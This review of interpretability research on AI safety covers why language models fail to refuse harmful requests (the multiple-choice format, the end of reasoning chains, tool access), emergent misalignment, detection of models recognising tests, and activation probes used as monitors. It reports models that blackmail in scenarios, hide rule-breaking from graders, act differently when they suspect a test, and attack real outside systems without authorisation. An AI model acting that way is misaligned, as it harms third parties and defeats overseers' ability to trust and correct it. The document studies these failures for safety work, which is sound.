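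Processing after the model recognizes a request as harmful may still contribute. Attention in Sarvam-30B's last layer works against refusal, and halving its output made the model refuse 54% of a set of harmful requests it had previously accepted. But the results may differ from those in *Minionese* mostly because of the languages tested. Sarvam-30B's developers built it for Hindi and Tamil, while the models in *Minionese* probably saw little Zulu or Yoruba in training.

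### Answering with a letter

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested how answer format affects refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Both models received questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They received each question in its usual multiple-choice form, with four options, and again as an open question without the options.

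Llama refused in about 10% of its replies to the open questions, and Qwen in about 1.3%. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions that Llama had refused in at least six of ten open attempts. Llama had the knowledge to choose the right option on those questions, and it was about as accurate on them as on questions it had never refused.

Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens to see where in the network each response formed. A tuned lens applies a small trained transformation to each layer's activations to estimate which token the model would predict from the information available at that layer. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. On open questions, the probability of a refusal's opening word rose gradually from about layer 11 in Llama.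 That probability hardly rose on the multiple-choice versions.

Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that choosing a letter competes with refusal. To test this, they removed the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal's opening word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads had little effect. This is some evidence of competition, but Llama was still much more likely to give a letter than to refuse, and refusal did not return in Qwen.

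The order of the layers suggests that something else weakens refusal earlier. In the open form, Llama's activations on mostly refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. In the multiple-choice form, the similarity was only about 0.035, close to the value for harmless text. This difference was already present at layer 11, before the answer letter emerged at layers 15 to 18. The heads removed in the experiment were in layers 24 to 31, so they cannot have caused it. Competition in the late layers may still help keep refusal from returning.

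The test's instruction to reply with only a letter probably caused the drop in Llama's tendency to refuse, which remained substantial when the options appeared without that instruction. The instruction may have made the model treat the question as a harmless exam item, or it may have blocked refusal even though the model still recognized the harm. Epifantsev and colleagues measured a refusal direction but did not separately measure whether the model recognized harm, so their results fit either explanation.

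A WMDP score measures a model's knowledge, not its willingness to help, so it does not show whether the model would explain the same material or refuse when asked openly. Answering a multiple-choice question without refusing is not necessarily a safety failure, because the correct answer is already among the options and choosing a letter gives the user much less than an open explanation could. To learn about refusal, evaluators also need to ask the questions in open-ended form.

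### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

In a reasoning model, a refusal can form or fail at any point in the chain of thought. To track this, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to estimate the probability that the model will refuse, which they call the refusal score. They trained it on refusals of harmful requests from AdvBench and on ordinary replies from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. They applied the probe at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

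In reasoning models with weak safety behaviour, the refusal score rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request, then levelled off about as high as in comparable models that refuse reliably. The score then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed template that closes the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. It was larger in deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which behaved more safely, showed little or no drop.

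Like post-instruction tokens, the closing tokens get any information about harm through attention, so Yin and colleagues examined each attention head at that position. They took what a single head adds to the residual stream, written Δh, and calculated its effect on the probe's output before conversion to a probability:

s = w · Δh + b

A low value of s means that the head pushes towards compliance, and only a small share of heads did so strongly. When Yin and colleagues removed the top 3% of these "refusal suppression heads", the share of harmful replies fell below 10%. This supports the idea that the models had the information they needed to refuse. But Yin and colleagues warn that removing many heads can make the output collapse. A model damaged in this way also writes fewer harmful replies, so counting harmful replies overstates how often the models recovered a proper refusal.

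They also used the cliff to choose training data. For each harmful example, they subtracted the final refusal score from the plateau score during reasoning, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a difference of 0.7. They trained on the 700 examples with the largest differences, from a pool of about 40,000. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after this training for two models previously trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

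| Safety examples used in training | JailbreakBench, Llama 8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak, Llama 8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| About 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The 700 examples produced most of the improvement that the full set did, and the models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by only about a percentage point. The small amount of data needed fits the view that the models already recognised harm. It is less clear that the cliff is a good way to choose the examples, because the comparison does not include 700 examples picked at random, which might have done nearly as well.

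The probe cannot separate harm from refusal. All its training examples of refusal involved harmful requests, and its examples of normal replies came from ordinary conversations. The plateau could therefore reflect recognition of harm, a tendency to refuse, or just words about crime in the chain of thought. The cliff could mean that the tendency to refuse disappears or that information about harm does not reach the closing tokens. In either case, the information was available earlier and did not determine the answer. Unless the plateau reflects only vocabulary, this favours a broken link between recognising harm and refusing over a loss of recognition. A probe also trained on harmless requests with alarming wording could rule out the vocabulary explanation.

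### Requests with tools attached

An agent with tools that complies with a harmful request can send an email or change a file, whereas a chat model only produces text. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when they have tools. They gave eight open models the same harmful tasks under several conditions. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each task with functions that could carry it out. The table shows how often the models refused.

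| Model | Ordinary chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
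| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Describing the model as an agent had little consistent effect on refusal. Refusal fell when the model could see the tools, even if the instructions asked for prose, and fell further when the instructions asked it to act. When tools were visible, Rodríguez and colleagues counted a response as compliant only if it called the relevant functions. This would miss harmful answers in prose, so the third column may understate the effect of seeing the tools.

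The models could still tell harmful tasks from harmless ones. Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harm direction from the chat versions and applied it to the tool versions, where its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.91, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 on chat prompts. This direction might partly reflect refusal, because it was closely aligned with their refusal direction and they took the readings just before the reply, where activations mostly reflect refusal according to Zhao and colleagues. But refusal alone could hardly explain the result for Llama 3.1 8B. When told to use the tools, it accepted nearly all the harmless tasks and refused fewer than 10% of the harmful ones, yet the chat direction still had an AUROC of 0.81. The direction may still have picked up differences in wording.

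Rodríguez and colleagues then compared refusal rates in chat and with tools for requests with equal harm readings. Most of the models refused even requests with low readings in chat, but with tools they refused mainly when the reading was high. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that tools raise the threshold for refusal.

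The size of that shift in the threshold is hard to interpret because the text describing the tools also changes the activations. If that text raised every harm reading by 2, the threshold would appear 2 higher even if the model still linked harm to refusal in the same way. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools moved activations along the harm direction no more than along random directions, so this effect could account for part of the shift. It would not explain why refusals became rarer, but equal readings with and without tools may not mean that the model recognizes harm equally strongly.

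The harm signal also came partly from different neurons in chat than with tools. Across neurons in the late MLPs, contributions to the signal in the two conditions correlated at only 0.11 to 0.45, while repeated measurements within either condition correlated at 0.96 or more in every model except gpt-oss. In six of the seven models, removing the neurons most specific to one condition weakened the harm signal in that condition more than removing the neurons most specific to the other. The exception was again gpt-oss, which has a mixture-of-experts design. The same test on attention heads gave no consistent result.

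Findings from chat may not apply to agents. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B refused almost equally often in chat, but with tools Llama refused 10% of the tasks and Gemma 67%. A harm direction computed from chat prompts may still be useful for an agent, but researchers would need to test it with the tools in place. Neurons that are important in chat may not play the same part in an agent.

The study also omits long tasks in which harm becomes apparent only after several harmless-looking steps, because it measures only the model's first response to a request. All the tasks came from AgentHarm, except in a smaller check on privacy scenarios. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where they could. They could not determine which stage of training caused the difference. Shallow safety alignment is one possible explanation, since a habit of opening a chat reply with "I cannot" may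 not carry over to a reply that opens with a function call.

### Lost recognition or a lost link

The evidence supports different diagnoses in the four conditions, with varying confidence.

| Condition | Evidence about harm | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Languages with very little training data | Close to unreadable in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu | Lost recognition |
| Languages with more training data, but less than English | Still readable, but the signal is often weaker than in English | Weakened recognition, with some evidence of a weaker link in Sarvam-30B |
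| Multiple-choice answers | No separate reading of harm | Cannot tell |
| Reasoning | A combined harm and refusal score stays high until the final tokens | Probably a lost link |
| Tools | Readable even when the model rarely refuses | Mainly a lost link |

The explanation for how tools change refusal is better supported than the one for reasoning, because researchers in the tool study measured the internal representation of harm in a model that had almost stopped refusing. Researchers could settle the explanation for multiple-choice questions by measuring this representation at the end of the question, with and without the instruction to answer by letter, and comparing hazardous questions with similarly worded harmless ones.

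## Rules, character and the sense of being tested

Besides having models refuse some requests from users, developers want to limit what models do of their own accord during legitimate tasks. For example, a model should not deceive the people it works for, blackmail anyone or break into systems it has no permission to use. These limits are harder to study than refusal because an agent may work for hours before it breaks a rule, and no stock phrase shows when it does. A refusal, by contrast, usually shows in the first few words of a reply, so researchers can compare thousands of refused and answered requests.

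A model's good behaviours could fail one at a time if separate rules maintain them, but should tend to fail together if they depend on the assistant's character. A model that behaves well mainly because it recognises a test may not behave well in real work. Much of the evidence from models' internals comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which studied their own models.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer becomes broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways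 to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations. They recorded how active each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features was on 44 test questions before and after the bad training. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. In ordinary text, the strongest of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

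Like the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues, their explanation starts from the many characters a base model learns. Strengthening a bad character makes wrong car advice more likely, so training on such advice strengthens the character, and the model also starts to show the character's other behaviour. Results from reinforcement learning support this explanation. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written example, yet rewarding wrong answers also produced broad misalignment. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the chains of thought of some reasoning models trained this way.

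Learned refusals gave little protection against misalignment from fine-tuning on wrong answers. After this fine-tuning, a version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Safety training did reduce the misalignment when the bad training used reinforcement learning.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, of four examples each, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The insecure-code training had evidently changed both the model's general disposition and its coding habits, and the two did not recover together.

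The evidence for the label "toxic persona" is weaker than the evidence for the steering effect. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, understatement or scathing reviews, so some may represent a tone of voice instead of a character. The toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, but this is less surprising given that Wang and colleagues had ranked features by how much their activation increased in several of the same models.

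*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), an outside check from the University of Bonn, compared four open models before and after similar training. Features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm became stronger, while features for safety and for the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering with single features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

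A feature found by comparing a model before and after bad training might be a symptom of the change rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore extracts a persona subspace before training any misaligned model, and uses random subspaces of the same size as controls. It also reports a test that separates persona from style.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. To decide between the two explanations, the paper proposes repeating the harmful training with an added objective that preserves how the model answers questionnaires in different characters. If the assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, that damage would not be necessary for misalignment.

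### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Anthropic's persona vector method starts from a named trait instead of a change in behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how an automated process takes a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and collects two contrasting groups of activations. The persona vector is the difference between the groups' means. Researchers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait, or measure activations along it to monitor the model. Researchers later extracted ten persona vectors, two for each dimension of a standard personality model, and found that they could combine them arithmetically, which suggests that traits are at least partly independent.

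In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant's character as a whole in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The work was part of a research programme connected with Anthropic. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate or a ghost, and averaged its activations over the replies for each role. In all three models, the direction along which these averages varied most ran from fantastical characters to roles much like the ordinary assistant.

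The Assistant Axis is a difference of means computed from the same data:

v = mean(default assistant) − mean(role averages)

Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to take on another identity. Qwen, for example, claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. Steering the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant along the same axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, although they had not been trained as assistants. The assistant character seems to draw on helpful human types in the training text.

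Position along the axis also affects conduct. Instructions to adopt a harmful persona raised the share of harmful replies from between 0.5% and 4.5% to between 65% and 89%. To counter this, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which intervenes only when the reading along the axis falls below a threshold τ. With v scaled to length 1, the formula is

x′ = x − min(v · x − τ, 0) v

If τ is 5 and the reading is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the reading becomes 5. A reading of 7 doesn't change. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold based on results from these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat too high. In one test conversation, the capped Qwen stayed in its role but either steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused.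 When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant instead of capping them, the models mostly still engaged with harmful questions but gave harmless answers. This looks more like a character's behaviour than a stock reply.

Readings along the axis also fell without any hostile instructions. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved away in conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI, a movement Lu and colleagues call "persona drift". In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping prevented this. However, the user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. The models may therefore have been responding to each message as it came rather than gradually slipping out of character.

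The axis measures how closely a model resembles the assistant, not how well it behaves. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but playing a demon led to more harmful replies. Across roles, a model's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the next turn at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15–27% of the variation. None of the three models was a frontier system, and none was using its reasoning mode.

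### One character or many rules

To test whether a model has learned a character or a set of rules, researchers can change one kind of behavior and see what else changes. The table compares the predictions of each view with the results so far.

| Intervention | Prediction for one character | Prediction for separate rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on bad advice in one field | Conduct worsens in general | Only advice in that field worsens | Malicious answers in unrelated fields |
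| Train the model to cheat on coding problems | Conduct worsens in general | Only coding worsens | More deception and sabotage of oversight, but no general malice |
| Retrain on good advice from another field | All bad conduct recovers | The original fault remains | General malice disappears, while insecure code recovers less fully |
| Strengthen the toxic persona feature | All kinds of misconduct increase | One kind increases | More illegal recommendations, but no more factual errors |
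| Increase or reduce sycophancy | Refusal changes too | Refusal stays the same | No consistent effect on refusal |

Neither account fits every row of the table. The results seem to reflect several broad traits, each covering a range of conduct, alongside narrower habits. The coding result comes from a preliminary experiment by Wang and colleagues, and the sycophancy result comes from the Qwen3.5 study of training one trait and testing another.

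Most of this evidence also concerns how good conduct breaks down. A villain's traits can override either a set of rules or a good character, so emergent misalignment doesn't show which one the model had before. A better test would teach a model one new limit, such as leaving certain files alone, and then measure deception and blackmail. If both declined, researchers could reverse the model's shift along the Assistant Axis. If that removed the wider improvement but the model still left the files alone, a character would explain the result.

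### Turning activations into text

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, and it may not mention this in its answer or its chain of thought. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a tool that can detect such unspoken content without a list of concepts to look for.

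A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modules, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one:

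loss = mean ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance that the text preserves:

share = 1 − loss / mean ‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished NLAs scored 0.6–0.8.

The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, and without preparation the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read a passage. The texts thus start as one model's guesses about another, and later training keeps whatever helps to rebuild the activation.

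### The blackmail test and 16 evaluations

One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In the published example, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention that the scenario might be a test. But the NLA's text for one of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

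Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for such signs in seven alignment and nine capability evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a text for each token and had a language model check whether the text referred to a test. If at least one text did, they counted the response as showing test recognition. By this measure, the rate of test recognition exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

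A response counts as recognition if even one of its 50 texts is flagged, so small errors add up. If the checker wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of responses, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. But under the same rule, fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude counted as recognition. In a separate sample of internal coding sessions, 2 of 50 did, and both were about designing evaluations. Error alone therefore does not explain a rate of 26% well.

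The figures also combine two kinds of recognition. On programming benchmarks, the texts sometimes name the benchmark, which the model may know from its training data. Recognising a benchmark question is less clearly relevant to the model's conduct than suspecting that someone has staged a moral dilemma.

In the blackmail test, the model openly stated that it recognized a test more often than the NLA detected this recognition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling 50 tokens from responses of several thousand. But even on tokens right next to an open statement, the NLA often showed no sign of recognition. Because an NLA can miss recognition that is present, a low detection rate is not good evidence that a model believes a scenario is real.

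### Plausible text that may be wrong

NLA texts often contain false details. For a line of verse about a carrot, one text quoted a sentence about a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such sentence. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics are right about 64% of the time, while specific quotations or numbers are right only 24% of the time. Both figures are for claims about the prompt, which anyone can check. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what the model was thinking.

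A more serious worry is that the verbaliser, rather than the original model, may be what recognises the test. An activation might represent only an engineer, an affair and a threatened shutdown. The verbaliser, as a copy of Claude, could infer from these that the scene is a safety test and write that down, even though the original model had not inferred it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this could happen in principle.

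They ran three checks. In the first, recognition was more common in evaluations than in real use. In the second, it fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, though several of the differences were too small to be reliable. A verbaliser that relied on the subject matter could pass both checks. The third is more convincing because the prompts didn't change. The researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from a direction for being under test, and the NLA measure rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations. The drop suggests that the NLA had been detecting a signal present in the model, although steering can also change the response itself.

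Another experiment tested whether the NLA's texts describe something the model uses. A user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

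The best check uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to please the automated graders used in training, and to hide this motive. Automated investigators with an NLA identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% for investigators with other tools. The texts can therefore reveal a motive that a model hides, but they usually did not lead the investigator to it. Anthropic released the code and several trained NLAs for open models, so other groups can test the method on those models. They can't repeat the measurements on Opus 4.6, because its weights are not public.

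### Whether recognising a test causes good conduct

Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons for not blackmailing Kyle, but its activations apparently also contained a suspicion that the scene was staged. Either could have led to the decision. To find out which did, researchers have to remove the suspicion and see whether the model's behavior changes.

The Decoder describes an experiment of this kind by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Covert rule-breaking increased when the researchers removed statements about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI models, and decreased when they added such statements. This evidence is causal, but it covers only cases where a model's written reasoning mentions being tested.

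Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, intervened on unspoken recognition. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculate how a small change to an activation h affects the final layer at the same token and at later ones:

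J = mean(∂h_final / ∂h)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it reflects a general readiness to say a word rather than the word's use in one context. Multiplying h by J, and then by the matrix that normally turns the final layer into word scores, gives a ranked list of words.

In Anthropic's alignment tests, the words listed for some activations included "fake" and "fictional", even though the model had not mentioned a test. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated these representations, the model could behave maliciously where it had not before. This is the most direct evidence that a model's unspoken recognition of a test can suppress bad behaviour.

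The ablation may also have disturbed other reasoning. Anthropic reports that when researchers suppress all the representations that the lens identifies, Claude still speaks fluently but loses its more complex reasoning. The result would be more convincing if removing equally active words on other subjects left the model's behaviour unchanged. Even a clear effect in one scenario would not show how much of a model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests.

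Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that ethical principles a model learns to state can also influence its conduct when it doesn't state them. They trained a model to state such principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations without the interruption, although they had not trained that behavior directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and ablating them largely undid the improvement. Because the researchers instilled these principles deliberately, the experiment leaves open whether ordinary training has the same effect.

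There have been few outside checks of this work. Anthropic invited commentaries, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers. They discuss Anthropic's findings but do not replicate the safety experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, which checks only the method.

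### Knowing a rule and breaking it

A model can also represent a rule while breaking it. During a training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The NLA texts described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's written reasoning did not mention this. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports a similar case, in which the model gave itself permission to edit a file and then removed the traces. Representations of concealment were active at the time, while the model described the change in a comment as innocent tidying. Anthropic described such cover-ups as extremely rare.

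In these cases the model apparently had the relevant information but acted anyway. This resembles what happens in agents with tools, where recognising harm no longer leads to refusal. However, the evidence comes from a few selected examples, and text generated after an act may describe what the model has just done rather than what it intended.

### The cybersecurity incidents

Four incidents in 2026 raised the same issue with real consequences. Claude models attempting simulated hacking exercises were told they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and they broke into outside organisations' systems. In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents to a mistaken belief, because the models had often described the internet as part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about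 the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

The new assessment combines the models' written reasoning, readings of their activations and resampling. In resampling, researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the record, change the evidence it is given and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth.

| Model | What it wrote | Result of resampling | Internal evidence |
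|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | That the environment was simulated | Continued despite clearer signs of reality, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous | Weak signs that its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it |
| Internal research model | That it had reached a copy of the internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped | Continued the attack in most repetitions | Weak signs that it explained away evidence in order to continue |
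| Claude Opus 4.7 | That the target was a real company and part of the exercise | Attacked much less often after hints that it had no authorisation | None in Anthropic's summary of the case |

The models seem to have failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 responded to information about authorisation but almost never looked for it, so a limit on scope had some effect on its behaviour once it had a reason to apply it. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, and even fairly clear signs that the environment was real did little to change its behaviour. At several points it reasoned that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real, which suggests it had no need to find out because the answer would hardly have affected what it did.

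Anthropic calls Mythos 5's reasoning biased. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies were much more likely to identify a real system. But the copies lacked the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet access, so part of the difference could come from Mythos 5 trusting that statement. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, which is harder to explain as an honest mistake.

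Anthropic describes the internal readings as only weakly suggestive evidence of what the models knew. The stronger evidence comes from changing the situation and observing the result. Anthropic also did not find a single cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in records from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued.

The incidents also make test recognition harder to use as a warning sign. Suspicion of a test accompanied good conduct in the blackmail scenario, but in the hacking exercises, models attacked real systems while saying they believed they were in a simulation. Researchers therefore can't predict how a model will behave from its belief that it is being tested unless they also know what it thinks the test permits.

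Anthropic has since recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but it can't show what they would do if they believed the environment was real.

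Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet in its own tests, where the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. This confirms that the model acts this way, but not the explanation of why it does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff for an initial eight weeks.

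## Monitoring and correcting models with internal readings

Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations after the model had attacked outside systems. A developer can also read activations while a model is running and block a reply before it reaches the user. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described probes it had built for this purpose. Methods for steering a model towards a better reply are less developed, and most published results on them come from small open models.

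### Why a probe costs so little

One way to monitor a chat model is to run another language model on every exchange. Anthropic's original system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from ordinary use.

A linear probe avoids most of this cost because the chat model has to compute its activations anyway to write a reply. The probe only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per number. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an example with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A probe that reads every layer needs

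2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as a probe. However, a probe is trained on one model's activations, so developers generally have to train a new one when they replace the model.

### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a probe detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million requests.

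| | Number of requests | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

The share of alarms that are correct is

90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

If the system refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of refused requests that were harmful only to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 47%.

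The probe is still useful for choosing which requests to check more closely. Out of a million requests, it flags about 1,090, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose a classifier that uses more compute then checks these, also detecting 90% of harmful requests but wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 81 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, so 89% of its alarms would be correct.

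This calculation assumes that the probe and the classifier make unrelated mistakes. But a harmless question about toxins that triggers the probe may well trigger the classifier too. The classifier also can't catch the ten harmful requests that the probe missed, so designers set the probe's threshold low and accept many more false alarms from it than they would if it made the final decision.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

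Cunningham and colleagues built a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When a probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it.

Training the probe was difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score a reply as the model writes it. Two replies may start identically before one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, even though it is harmless.

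Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by changing how much each position counts in training. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time, then gave each position t the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ)

Here zₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. With τ = 1 and two positions, scored −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.007 and 0.993. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for a low score on a harmless opening, even if the exchange later becomes harmful, but heavily penalises it for a high score in a harmless exchange.

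One test of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe did nearly as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so it may respond partly to the subject of a conversation.

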